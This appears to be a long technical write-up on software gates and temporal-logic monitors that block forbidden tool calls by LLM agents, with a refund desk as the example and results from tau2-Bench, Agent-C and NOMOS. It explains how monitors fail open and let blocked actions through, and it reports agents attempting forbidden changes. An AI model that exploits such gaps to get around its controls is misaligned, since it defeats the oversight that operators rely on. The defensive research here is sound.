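Reddy and colleagues' gates fail open. If a gate raises an error, the software records the error and runs the call anyway, so a bug in a gate can't block legitimate work. That is reasonable in an experiment, but at a refund desk the agent could pay an unverified refund whenever the gate's database connection was down but the tool's was still working.

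Some systems fail open (they allow an action when its check fails) without making this obvious. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports fail-open handling in 30 of the 40 open-source agents it examined. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has an optional check in which a model judges whether a proposed call complies with a security policy. The check returns "allow" if the model's reply is empty, if the program can't parse it, or if the request fails. Five of the check's six possible exits allow the call. Two later checks would block the call on an error, but the first check has already turned the error into an ordinary approval, so neither acts.

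Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users add their own scripts that can block its actions. In one of Anthropic's examples, a script blocks any shell command containing `rm -rf`, which deletes whole folders. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, exit code 2 blocks the action, while any other error code only produces a warning. A script that crashed with code 1 would let the deletion go ahead.

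*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) took the opposite approach, with a gate that blocks a call on any error, including missing or malformed data. On the airline, retail and telecom tasks of *τ²-Bench*, the gate stopped 1,702 calls, 72 of them (4%) because of faults in the software that supplied its data. At a busy refund desk, such faults could regularly cause a small share of customers' valid requests to fail, and the agent would be unable to explain why.

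Such failures can also make a check look better than it is. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested language models as reviewers of proposed actions. One small model gave no usable decision in 117 to 124 of 160 cases because its output had the wrong format. Each unusable output blocked the action, and the counts of prevented harm did not distinguish it from a denial. Constraining the output to a fixed format solved the problem. A deterministic gate has no model output to parse, but its log should still distinguish actions the policy forbids from checks that failed.

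For payments, failing closed seems clearly better, because a delayed refund costs less than a wrong one. The check on adding a note to a ticket could fail open. A payment gate that fails open does less harm if a database trigger also enforces the transition table, but the trigger wouldn't enforce a rule that exists only in the gate.

### The order of the gates

Reddy and colleagues run their gates one after another and stop at the first rejection. A call runs only if every gate allows it, so the order of the gates doesn't affect whether the call runs, but it does affect which message the agent gets. Suppose an agent tries to approve a $620 refund that is still in the "requested" state. One gate would reject this because nobody has verified the refund, and another because only a manager may approve that amount. If the amount gate comes first, the agent may fetch a manager before finding out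 that the receipt still needs checking.

Order matters much more when a rule can also give permission. In *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), a model describes each call with five attributes, such as whether the arguments match the user's request, and a fixed list of rules then determines whether the call is allowed. The first matching rule applies, and the final rule denies everything else. A broad permission near the top of such a list could override a prohibition further down. *Metis* (2026) guards against one case of this by checking whether the agent is in planning mode before applying ordinary rules, so an old permission can't let a planning agent change anything.

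The order of AWS's rules doesn't matter. A matching prohibition always overrides a matching permission, and the software denies a call that matches neither. This makes the rules easier to maintain when several people edit them, since nobody has to work out where a new rule belongs.

### What a useful rejection contains

An agent needs different information depending on why its call failed. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, distinguish temporary failures, failures that a changed call could fix, and failures that the agent can't fix. For a refund, the messages might be:

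- "The status check is unavailable. Try the same call again."
- "R-1042 is at requested. Check the receipt before requesting approval and payment."
- "R-1042 was denied and cannot be paid. Tell the customer."

Without such guidance, agents can give up too early as well as repeat themselves. Woo and colleagues gave six open models a temporary error, where the right response was to repeat the call. Five of the six repeated it in at most 37% of cases.

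Studies that compared bare denials with explained ones found that explanations helped moderately. In Sankar and colleagues' test, naming the violated rule and adding a hint cut the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. The share of denied actions that the agent later carried out legally rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. That is still low, but many of the denied actions, such as refunding a non-refundable ticket, had no legal version.

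Ma and colleagues reran 70 cases in which their gate had denied a tool call. When the agent received the reason, it finished the user's task after half of the denials. It finished the task after 32.5% of denials when told only "Tool call denied" and after 34.9% when given no message. The samples were small, so the last two figures are effectively the same.

In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) tested which part of an error message helps agents. Agents played 50 text-based games with up to four model calls each. A message with the location of the error, the value found and a list of permitted alternatives raised the success rate by 44 percentage points for one model and 42 for another. Most of the gain came from the alternatives, and without them agents did little better than with the raw error. Plain prose worked about as well as a structured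 record.

Listing alternatives is riskier at a refund desk. The message in the example above lists "verified" as a permitted next status, so an agent trying to issue the refund might set that status without opening the receipt, and the gate would allow it. A better message would name the work that has to be done first, and a better design would let only the receipt-checking tool set the status to "verified".

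Software can sometimes find a permitted alternative to a denied call. Sankar and colleagues took 252 calls that their gate had denied because of a wrong argument and searched for a permitted version of each. They found one for 88 of them, typically within 2 milliseconds. In most of these 88, the agent had tried to refund the wrong payment method, and the corrected call used the original one. They ran the search after the conversations had ended, so it's unclear how much the suggestions would have helped the agents.

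*What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) reports that agents failed to repair calls even though the error message contained everything they needed. This may be because the failed call stays in the model's input and the model copies it. But when Woo and colleagues removed the failed call, some Llama models kept calling a tool that could never succeed. Putting the guidance in a new message after the failed call avoided this. It also raised success by 14.2 points for small models on one benchmark, but had no measurable effect on another.

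### Four gates at an airline desk

Reddy and colleagues published the most detailed test of gates in July 2026. They used the 50 airline tasks of *τ²-Bench*, where many tools are permissive. With gpt-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of the failures were silent wrong states, with no tool error to reveal them. They then added four gates, which they had written by hand, whereas Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, generate gates from the policy text:

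- Cancellation eligibility blocks a cancellation unless the fare, timing, insurance and flights already flown make it legal.
- Baggage allowance blocks a baggage change that misprices free bags or removes bags against the policy.
- Passenger count blocks any change to the number of passengers.
- Read before write blocks a change to a record that the agent hasn't yet read in the session.

Each task ran five times with the gates and five times without, for 250 trials per condition. The researchers repeated the gpt-4o-mini test with 15 new random seeds per task. They also ran the original design once with gpt-5.2, a much stronger model.

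| Model | Tasks | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | all 50 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini, new seeds | all 50 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| gpt-4o-mini | the 26 where a gate rejected a call | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| gpt-4o-mini | the other 24 | 46.7% | 51.7% |
| gpt-5.2 | all 50 | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| gpt-5.2 | the 18 where a gate rejected a call | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| gpt-5.2 | the other 32 | 76.9% | 74.4% |

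The gpt-4o-mini result is reliable for these tasks, since it was almost the same with new seeds. The gates also made the agent more consistent, raising the share of tasks it solved in all five attempts from 8.0% to 26.0%. The gpt-5.2 result is less certain because nobody has replicated it and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. However, this stronger model still attempted forbidden changes, since the gates rejected at least one call in 43 of its 250 trials.

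Blocking an agent makes it more successful because the benchmark scores the final database, and a forbidden cancellation causes an error there that the agent can't undo. When the right outcome is to change nothing, a blocked agent can pass without finding another solution.

In Task 48, for example, the customer gives a false booking time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The gate reads the time from the reservation, so the customer's claim has no effect on it. Across several model settings, agents with gates passed all 16 attempts, while agents without gates passed at most 1 of 16.

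The study didn't test whether clearer instructions would have worked as well. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the information in the rejection messages. Zhang and colleagues' airline experiment suggests that this could matter, since showing the agent the relevant state helped almost as much as refusing forbidden changes. Reddy and colleagues also developed and tested their gates on the same 50 tasks, so new seeds can't show how well the gates would handle new requests.

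### What the average precision hides

Gate precision is the share of a gate's rejections that stopped a real violation. To estimate it, Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked change with the benchmark's answer key. They counted a block as correct if the key also leaves that change out, and as false if the key includes it. The audit covered the four gates and a fifth candidate for basic economy fares. They also removed each gate in turn from the set of five and measured how the success rate changed:

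| Gate | Rejections | Correct | False | Precision | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 0 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read before write | 90 | 70 | 20 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 3 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 0 | 100% | +4 points |

Taken together, the gates made 320 rejections, of which 257 were correct:

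(161 + 70 + 2 + 15 + 9) / (161 + 90 + 42 + 18 + 9) = 257 / 320 ≈ 80%

The 80% average precision depends heavily on the cancellation gate, which produced half of all the rejections and made no mistakes. Without it, precision falls to 96 out of 159, or 60%. The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 rejections and produced almost two-thirds of the false blocks.

The average also depends on what customers ask for. If baggage requests were four times as common and each gate kept the same precision, 263 of 446 rejections (59%) would be correct. A company should therefore audit each gate separately, and check it again when the mix of requests changes.

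The figures for individual gates are also uncertain. Nine correct blocks out of nine is weak evidence of high precision, since a gate with a true precision of 75% would get that result about one time in 13. The 161 cancellation blocks came from repeated runs of the same 50 tasks, so they cover far fewer than 161 different situations. Some of the 20 false blocks by the read-before-write gate may be a product of the method. The changes matched the answer key, but the gate blocked them only because the agent hadn't read the record first. An agent that read it and tried again would have lost one step.

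### Why success rose when gates came out

Removing any gate except the cancellation gate raised the success rate. The baggage gate blocked changes that customers were entitled to, so an agent couldn't complete tasks that required them. This is probably why removing that gate helped.

Correct blocks don't always help the agent complete its task either. In task 39, a gate correctly rejected gpt-4o-mini's call, and the agent kept getting the same rejection without finding a permitted plan, failing all five attempts. The gate kept a forbidden change out of the database, but the task counted as a failure with or without the gate.

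That can explain why a gate adds nothing, but not why removing the passenger-count gate would raise success by 4 points when all nine of its blocks were correct. Without the gate, either those forbidden changes would have corrupted the database or the airline's own tool would have rejected them, and neither outcome would turn many failures into successes.

Chance probably explains much of the column. If p is the agent's success rate on one task, the average of p(1 − p) over all tasks measures how much repeated runs vary, and it equals pass^1 minus pass^2. With four gates, that is 42.0% − 33.2% = 8.8%. Over 250 trials, the standard error of one success rate is √(0.088 / 250), or about 1.9 points, and the standard error of the difference between two rates is about 2.7 points. If the removal runs were the same size, only the 6-point change stands out, and it wouldn't be very surprising for chance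 to produce one such result among five.

All five changes are also measured against the same baseline, the runs with every gate in place. If those runs went badly by chance, every removal would look like an improvement. A larger set of six gates scored 46.0%, the best result in the study for gpt-4o-mini, which also suggests that extra gates did not generally lower scores.

The same uncertainty affects the audit's main conclusion. Reddy and colleagues attribute almost all of the 12-point gain to the cancellation gate, but removing it lowered the score by only 2 points. That is one task out of 50, so task 48 alone could account for the drop. The cancellation gate is clearly the most accurate and most active gate, but the removal test doesn't establish how much of the gain it produced.

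### Where a gate helps

Reddy and colleagues also tested gates where they expected no benefit, on eight retail tasks whose tools mostly enforce the rules themselves. Agents succeeded in 40 of 64 trials without gates and 37 of 64 with them, a difference well within chance. Much of the drop came from a bug in one gate, which blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. A company whose tools already enforce most of its rules gains little from gates and has to maintain a second copy of each rule.

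Another control used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a general test of tool use. The gate never rejected anything in 200 tasks, because the agents made other kinds of mistakes, such as calling tools in the wrong order. Success was 52.5% without the gate and 51.0% with it, so scores can differ by 1.5 points even when the gate does nothing.

A gate is most useful on a permissive tool, meaning one that would accept a call that breaks the rule. A program must also be able to check the rule from current data, which excludes judgements such as whether a claim is credible. Finally, the task must give the agent some reason to break the rule. WorkBench, a set of simulated office tasks, has permissive tools and rules that a program can check, but its users are cooperative, so the agent has little reason to break the rules. In a trial of five gates on WorkBench, only one rejected any calls.

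Sankar and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their gate didn't raise the success rate on *τ²-Bench*, which was 72.7% without the gate, 70.9% when denials came with an explanation and 68.9% when they didn't. But when they replayed the ungated runs, they found only 28 out of 1,390 (about 2%) in which the agent had demonstrably made a forbidden change. Reddy and colleagues' gates rejected something in 33% of gpt-4o-mini's trials, so they had many more failures to prevent.

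The overall gain is roughly the share of tasks in which a gate rejects something, multiplied by the gain on those tasks. For gpt-4o-mini, this is 26/50 × 19.2, or about 10 points of the 12.4-point overall gain. When Reddy and colleagues picked eight tasks with many violations, the gain grew to 30 points. At a refund desk where a gate rejected a call in 2% of requests, the success rate could rise by at most 2 points. That would be hard to notice in a monthly report, even if one of the blocked calls was a large payment to the wrong person.

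## Rules about the order of earlier actions

A gate that reads only the current record can't enforce the rule "verify this customer's identity before opening this customer's order". The identity check leaves refund R-1042 at "requested", and reading an order doesn't change any status. Whether the agent may open the order depends on what it did earlier in the conversation.

Agents do break this rule. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a retail task from τ-bench in which a customer gave an order number and asked to return a camera. The agent opened the order and disclosed its details without first finding out who the customer was. A second language model was checking the agent's actions against the written policy and did not stop it.

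### Remembering facts or keeping a log

One remedy is to add states that record earlier actions. The company could split "requested" into "requested, identity unknown" and "requested, identity checked", and do the same for the other five statuses, which makes 12 states. To also record whether the agent has opened the receipt and whether the customer has confirmed the payment method, it would need 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48. Recording n yes/no facts multiplies the number of states by up to 2ⁿ, so ten facts would turn six statuses into as many as 6,144 states.

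The number of possible combinations is smaller when the facts depend on each other. If n steps must happen in one fixed order, only n + 1 combinations can occur: none done, the first done, the first two done, and so on.

Nobody has to write out all the combinations, either. Schneider recommends in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) keeping such facts in separate variables, with conditions that read and update them. Ten yes/no facts then take ten bits, and each rule mentions only the facts it needs. For a refund, the variables could be extra columns in the database that a guard reads.

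A column is a poor place to record an identity check, though, because the check applies only to the person in the current conversation. If the column stayed at "yes", somebody else could ask about the same refund tomorrow without being checked.

The other remedy is to log the conversation's tool calls, with their arguments and results, and check each proposed call against this log, which researchers call a trace. Reddy and colleagues' read-before-write gate at the airline desk worked this way. As with version numbers, the software has to keep the log itself rather than rely on the agent's account of what it did.

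### One formula and its monitor

Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs, is a compact way to write rules about traces. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic. G p means p holds at every step, and F p means p holds now or at some later step. p W q, read "p weak until q", means p holds at every step until q happens, or forever if q never happens.

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, use weak until for prerequisites such as checking a distance before booking travel. The identity rule has the same form. For every customer c:

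¬open(c) W identified(c)

The symbol ¬ means "not", open(c) is true when the agent opens an order belonging to c, and identified(c) is true when an identity check for c succeeds. The formula holds for a conversation in which the agent neither identifies anyone nor opens an order.

To turn the formula into a program, write φ for the whole formula and split it into a condition on the present step and a condition on the rest of the trace:

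φ = identified(c) or (¬open(c) and φ holds from the next step on)

Each call then has one of three effects. A successful identity check satisfies φ permanently. If the agent opens the order first, both sides of the "or" are false, and nothing that happens later can make φ true. After any other call, φ itself is still the condition that the rest of the trace must meet. So for each customer the monitor needs two working states, and it blocks the one call that would break the rule:

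| Monitor's state | Identity check succeeds | Agent tries to open an order | Any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Cleared | Blocked | Waiting |
| Cleared | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared |

In Python, a set can hold the customers whose monitors have reached "cleared":

```python
class IdentityMonitor:
    def __init__(self):
        self.cleared = set()      # empty at the start of each conversation

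    def before_call(self, tool, args, db):
        if tool == "open_order":
            owner = db.owner(args["order"])
            if owner not in self.cleared:
                return "reject", "Identify this order's customer first."
        return "allow", None

    def after_call(self, tool, result):
        if tool == "identify_customer" and result.ok:
            self.cleared.add(result.customer)
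```

Suppose the agent tries to open an order belonging to customer C-17. The set is empty, so the monitor rejects the call. The agent then runs the identity check, which succeeds for C-17, and the same call goes through. If the agent next tries to open an order belonging to C-23, the monitor rejects that call. A single yes/no flag would have allowed it, so a dishonest customer could have identified themselves truthfully and then asked about a stranger's order.

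As with the refund gate, any other tool that reveals order details, such as a search tool, needs the same check. The identity check may also be weak. For example, τ-bench's retail policy accepts an email address, or a name and postcode, which a stranger may well know.

A company with many such rules can run a separate monitor for each, as with gates, or use an existing monitoring engine. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) names MonPoly and DejaVu as engines for rules that contain variables for customers, orders or other data.

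### Tool sequence guardrails at American Express

American Express, in *Improving Correctness in Agentic AI with Execution Guardrails* (2026), describes much the same design under the name Tool Sequence Guardrails. In its example, an agent must verify an identity, validate an account, approve a transaction and then execute the transfer. Before each call, a control layer checks that the required earlier steps have finished, that the call belongs at this point in the workflow, and that the agent hasn't exceeded a limit on repeated calls. If the agent requests the transfer before the approval, the layer rejects the call and names the missing step.

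These four steps have a fixed order, so only five combinations can occur, and an ordinary status column could enforce the order. The limit on repeated calls also needs a counter.

The July post on the company's technology blog reports no measurements, such as a count of blocked calls or a comparison with an unguarded agent. It presents the guardrails as a design pattern and doesn't describe a system in use. The post is evidence that a large payments company considers skipped steps worth preventing in software, but it doesn't show how well this prevention works. Rejecting a call also leaves the missing step to the agent, which may not take it.

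### What blocking cannot achieve

Schneider's paper explains why a monitor that can only block has this weakness. The monitor observes only the steps so far, so it can reject a trace only if those steps show, at some definite point, that the trace is bad. Since the agent might stop at any moment, whatever the monitor has allowed so far must already be acceptable.

Rules that fit these limits are called safety properties. A rule P is a safety property if every trace σ that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair:

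if σ breaks P, then for some i, the first i steps of σ followed by any steps at all also break P

The identity rule is a safety property because the agent can't undo opening an order. More generally, access rules that depend on history are safety properties, as Basin (2012) notes.

A monitor that can only reject calls can't enforce the rule "every approved refund must eventually be paid", written G(approved → F paid). However long a refund has been waiting, the agent could still pay it with its next call, so no finite log breaks the rule and the monitor never has grounds to reject a call. The monitor could block everything except payment once a refund is approved, but the agent could then stop making calls. Schneider gives a similar example of a seller who, after taking a customer's money, may do nothing except provide the service. A monitor can enforce that restriction, but it can't make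 the seller provide the service.

A deadline such as "pay within five days of approval" is a safety property, because if payment hasn't been made by the sixth day, the log contains a violation that no later action can undo. But a monitor can't enforce it, since time passes even when the agent is blocked. If the rule instead required payment within ten tool calls, the monitor could prevent a violation by halting the agent before the tenth. The agent would then have complied with the rule without paying the customer.

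### Monitors that delay or add actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors that can also hold back a program's actions or insert new ones. They required a monitor's output to obey the rule and to preserve the meaning of any sequence of actions that already obeyed it.

In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a client at a market takes some apples and must pay for them. The monitor holds back the "take" action until the client pays, then releases both actions together. If the client does something else first, the monitor issues a warning and cancels the transaction. Ligatti and colleagues proved that a monitor with these capabilities can enforce any property of finite sequences, because it can hold back every action until the sequence so far satisfies the property.

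A monitor's ability to hold back actions is of limited use with an agent, because an agent usually needs the result of one call before it can choose the next, and a held action has no result yet. Ligatti and colleagues found that the monitor's extra powers add nothing when each action has to go through before the program continues and the program can attempt its actions in any order. Under those conditions, the monitor can again enforce only safety properties.

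Delays can still work for calls whose results the agent doesn't need. For instance, a company could hold a payment until the agent has written the confirmation email, then release both, much as Cordon commits a group of pending effects together.

A monitor can insert a missing action only if it can perform that action itself. It can't supply a manager's approval or a password it doesn't have. For a step that software can carry out alone, such as paying an approved refund, the simplest solution is a workflow engine, which starts the step without waiting for the agent.

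### Duties that are still open at the end

A rule that requires an action "eventually" can be checked definitively once the conversation ends. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses a version of temporal logic for finite traces. If the agent hasn't yet taken a required step, the duty is pending, and the paper's monitor lets the agent continue. The monitor blocks a call if nothing the agent does later could satisfy the rule. A duty still pending when the session ends counts as a violation.

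Anand and colleagues go further by treating the end of the session as a call that the monitor can block. In their example, an agent that books business trips must check the distance before booking, must not book a flight for less than 500 km, and must eventually make a booking. Without the monitor, agents often never booked anything. If an agent tries to finish early, the monitor blocks the attempt and suggests a call that would bring the agent closer to booking.

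Anand and colleagues find such calls by turning the rules into a game on a finite graph. The agent chooses a call, and its environment determines the result, such as whether a booking succeeds. The researchers work through the graph in advance to identify which calls would make a violation unavoidable and which make progress.

They tested this on three benchmarks covering eight kinds of work and report that it made small open models more compliant than unguarded commercial ones. The monitor still can't guarantee the booking, because the airline's system might stay down or the agent might keep ignoring the advice until it runs out of steps. A language model also interprets the task and any tool results written in prose, and if it makes an error, the deterministic part may work from wrong information.

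### Agent-C's rules and solver

Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C, a system that checks order rules while the model is writing a tool call. Its rule language has five main predicates. `Before` requires an earlier call, `After` requires a later one, and `Seq` requires two calls to occur in order. `Forall` restricts every call to a tool, and `Exists` requires at least one. Rules can also refer to the results of earlier calls and to current data. For the refund desk, the identity rule might be:

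```
before(
  open_order(order=o), True,
  f: identify_customer(email=.*),
  output(f) != "not found" && state(owner(o)) == output(f)
)
```

The `True` means the rule applies to every order. The last line requires that the check found somebody and that this person owns the order.

Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic, which can make statements about all steps t or some step t′. Here, the translation is:

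for every t: if the call at t is open_order, then there is some t′ < t at which the call is identify_customer, its output isn't "not found", and its output is the owner of the order opened at t

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and passes the trace and the rules to Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions has a solution. A solution exists if some continuation of the trace would satisfy every rule. If `open_order` is the first call, no earlier step t′ exists, so there is no solution and Agent-C discards the call. If a successful identity check came earlier, t′ can be the step of that check, and Agent-C allows the call.

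An `After` rule can usually still be satisfied while the conversation is going, because the required call could come later. Agent-C therefore checks again when the model tries to finish, and marks the session as an error if a required call is missing. Its formal guarantee covers only sessions that end without that mark, which is the limit we would expect from Schneider's argument.

A gate normally returns an error to the agent when it rejects a call, but Agent-C first tries to get a different call from the model. With open models, it can erase the rejected call and generate another from the same point. Commercial providers don't allow this, so Agent-C sends them the whole input again. If it still has no legal call after a set number of attempts, it records an error message for the model to read.

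Erasing works better than asking again. With Qwen3-8B on the retail tasks, the agent completed 42.1% of tasks without breaking a rule (its utility) when erasing was used, compared with 36.5% when asking again was used. Erasing also used 40% fewer output tokens.

### What 100% conformance means

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, plus 34 tasks they wrote themselves in which the customer wants something forbidden. Conformance is the share of runs in which the agent kept to the rules. Their headline figures for two models from 2025 are:

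| Model | Conformance without Agent-C | With Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The separate results are more informative:

| Model and tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 115 retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
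| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 50 airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 34 hostile | 35.3% | – | – |
| GPT-5, 115 retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, 50 airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5, 34 hostile | 74.5% | – | – |

Weighting these conformance rates by the number of tasks gives the headline 77.4% and 83.7%, so those averages include the hostile customers. With ordinary retail customers, both models already kept to the rules more than 90% of the time. The headline utility figures are harder to explain, because the same weighting over the ordinary tasks gives similar gains but levels several points lower. On that weighting, utility rises from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5.

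Utility can also rise without any benefit to the customer, because a run that reaches the right result counts as a success only if it includes the identity check.

Agent-C's 100% conformance follows from its design. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies so far, any call that Agent-C allows keeps it compliant. Compliance here means following the rules as encoded, so conformance would still be 100% if the company forgot a rule or wrote one too loosely.

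For example, to enforce the rule about getting a customer's consent, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, which records in the trace that the customer has agreed. The agent calls this tool itself, so if it mistook an impatient complaint for a "yes", it could record an approval, and the change that followed would satisfy the rule. Concordat at least looked for the word "yes" in the customer's own message.

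Agent-C also assumes that no other program changes the data while it is checking, so a refund desk would still need the database trigger.

The gains were larger for weaker models. With Agent-C, Qwen3-32B's conformance on the retail tasks rose from 37.7% to 100% and its utility from 25.5% to 53.3%. AgentSpec, with the same policy written in its own rule language, reached 84.1% conformance and 37.4% utility. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec had slightly higher utility than Agent-C (38.7% against 35.8%), but its conformance was only 79.3%. Ordinary tasks took Qwen3-32B an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without a guardrail.

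### One set of rules to score, block and train

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use temporal rules for three purposes: to score finished runs, to block calls and to train a model. Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is

C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)

If the weights of all the rules add up to 20, an agent that breaks one rule of weight 4 scores 0.8. The score includes rules that require something to happen eventually, but the software can't use those rules to block calls.

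The tests used artificial procedures with loops and branches, built from arithmetic tools with names like `tool_a`. Seven models each did 360 runs in each of three settings. In the first, the software only scored the run. In "block-and-warn", it rejected a call that broke a rule, but accepted the call if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. In "soft-block", it rejected repeated calls too, and ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

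| Model | Scoring only | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn helped five of the seven models and raised the average score from 0.76 to 0.85. Agents can still insist after a warning, so it isn't a hard limit, but they rarely did. Soft-block is stricter, yet its average was 0.75. When the software ends a run, the agent can't complete the remaining steps, which also count as violations in the score. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping a real procedure halfway could also leave records inconsistent.

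Agents also skipped or reordered steps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of its unblocked runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of calls. Some of these failures are probably harmless, because the rules came from a reference run, and an agent that made several independent calls at once could break them without affecting the answer. At a refund desk, a company should require steps to follow a set order only where the order matters.

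In the training experiment, Elkoussy and Perez rewarded a small model, Qwen3-4B, for compliance (half of the reward), correct answers (a quarter) and similarity to the reference run (a quarter). On two kinds of procedure absent from its training, its compliance rose from 0.628 to 0.803 and its share of correct answers from 7.7% to 46.2%. On the full benchmark, compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775, and the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1.

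The reward also depended on correct answers and similarity to the reference run, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the compliance score. It also covered only one small model. With a compliance of 0.775, the trained model still broke many rules, so a company using it would still need to block forbidden calls.

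## Writing and maintaining the rules

A hard limit enforces its rule as written, including any mistakes. The refund company has only eight permitted moves and one guard to get right, but most companies have many kinds of record, and they wrote their policies for people to read.

### From policy to working rule

For refunds, the work has six parts:

| Work | For refunds | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
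| Finding the states | Six statuses | Leaving out "on hold", so a doubtful claim has nowhere to wait |
| Listing transitions | Eight permitted moves | Forgetting that customers may cancel after approval |
| Writing guards | Only a manager may approve more than $500 | Writing "below 500" instead of "up to 500" |
| Connecting rules to tools | The gate checks `set_status` | Missing a second tool that sends money |
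| Testing | All 30 pairs of statuses, and amounts around $500 | Testing only the moves that should succeed |
| Updating | A new fraud check | Changing the trigger but not the gate |

With n statuses there are n(n − 1) possible moves between them, so adding one more status adds 2n moves. If the refund company added an "on hold" status to its current six, it would have to decide whether to allow each of 12 more moves, though most of those decisions are obvious.

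A company can usually start from its old software, which already contains many of its rules. *From Code to Requirements* (2026) describes agents that recover such rules from code. People spent about 18 hours reviewing the results, and the model calls cost $1.18. The paper compares this with 34,981 hours of manual work, a figure that was calculated rather than measured. Rules recovered this way describe what the software does, which may differ from what the company wants.

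### How long it takes

Few publications report how long it takes to write rules. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents formal rules for the airline and retail desks of *τ²-Bench* and for a set of file and document tasks. A language model drafted the rules, and the researchers then went through each policy clause by clause. This took a few hours per domain and produced 24, 33 and 41 rules. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) puts manual rule-writing at five to eight minutes per rule for experienced annotators, excluding the time to settle disagreements. *ActPlane* (2026), which enforces rules on coding agents through the operating system, estimates that a hand-written rule costs about $11 of an engineer's time, or perhaps ten minutes.

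These figures are all rough, but they are fairly consistent, at five to ten minutes per rule. At that rate, one person could write about 50 rules in a working day.

Models draft rules much faster than people. In the *ActPlane* test, GPT-5.5 turned 607 policies into 1,283 lines of rules in 34 minutes, for about $17. Every rule compiled after at most one retry, but that only shows their syntax was valid. People still have to check the meaning, and they miss errors. When He and colleagues audited their test results, they found wrong or missing rules that the earlier clause-by-clause check had not caught.

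None of these studies reports how long each of the six parts of the work took. They also don't measure how long it takes to update the rules after a policy changes, or how long a company needs to decide on its policy in the first place. Deciding whether an approved refund may still be denied, for example, could easily take longer than ten minutes.

### NOMOS and the defects in drafted rules

Yu and colleagues published the most detailed account of what goes wrong when a model drafts the rules. Their compiler, NOMOS, dates from October 2026 and turns a written policy into a gate in four passes:

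1. Parse: ordinary code splits the policy into clauses and records where each one came from.
2. Extract: a language model turns each clause into candidate rules. It has to pick each condition from a fixed vocabulary, such as "the order is not pending". NOMOS runs this pass five times because the output varies.
3. Resolve: ordinary code checks each candidate against the list of tools and their arguments, and repairs or rejects the defective ones. A vote then removes rules that only a minority of the five runs produced.
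4. Materialize: ordinary code writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence behind it, and a report of every repair and rejection.

Each rule names a condition and the tools it covers. A prohibition blocks those tools while the condition is true, and a precondition blocks them until it is true. When data is missing, a precondition blocks the call and a prohibition allows it, so NOMOS prefers preconditions for confirmation and authorisation.

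The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. This included the two lookup tools the agent uses to authenticate customers, so no retail conversation could have got past authentication. A refund company would make the same mistake if it blocked all work on unverified refunds, including the receipt check.

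NOMOS repairs this with a subtraction:

tools to block = tools the rule covers − tools that can satisfy the rule

The second set comes from a table that a person prepares in advance. The other checks are similarly simple comparisons of names, so they need no language model or theorem prover. These are the defects they found:

| Defect | Airline, of 79 candidates | Retail, of 53 candidates |
|---|---|---|
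| The rule blocked a tool needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| A confirmation rule covered tools that only read data | 5 | 0 |
| The rule read an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No tool could ever satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
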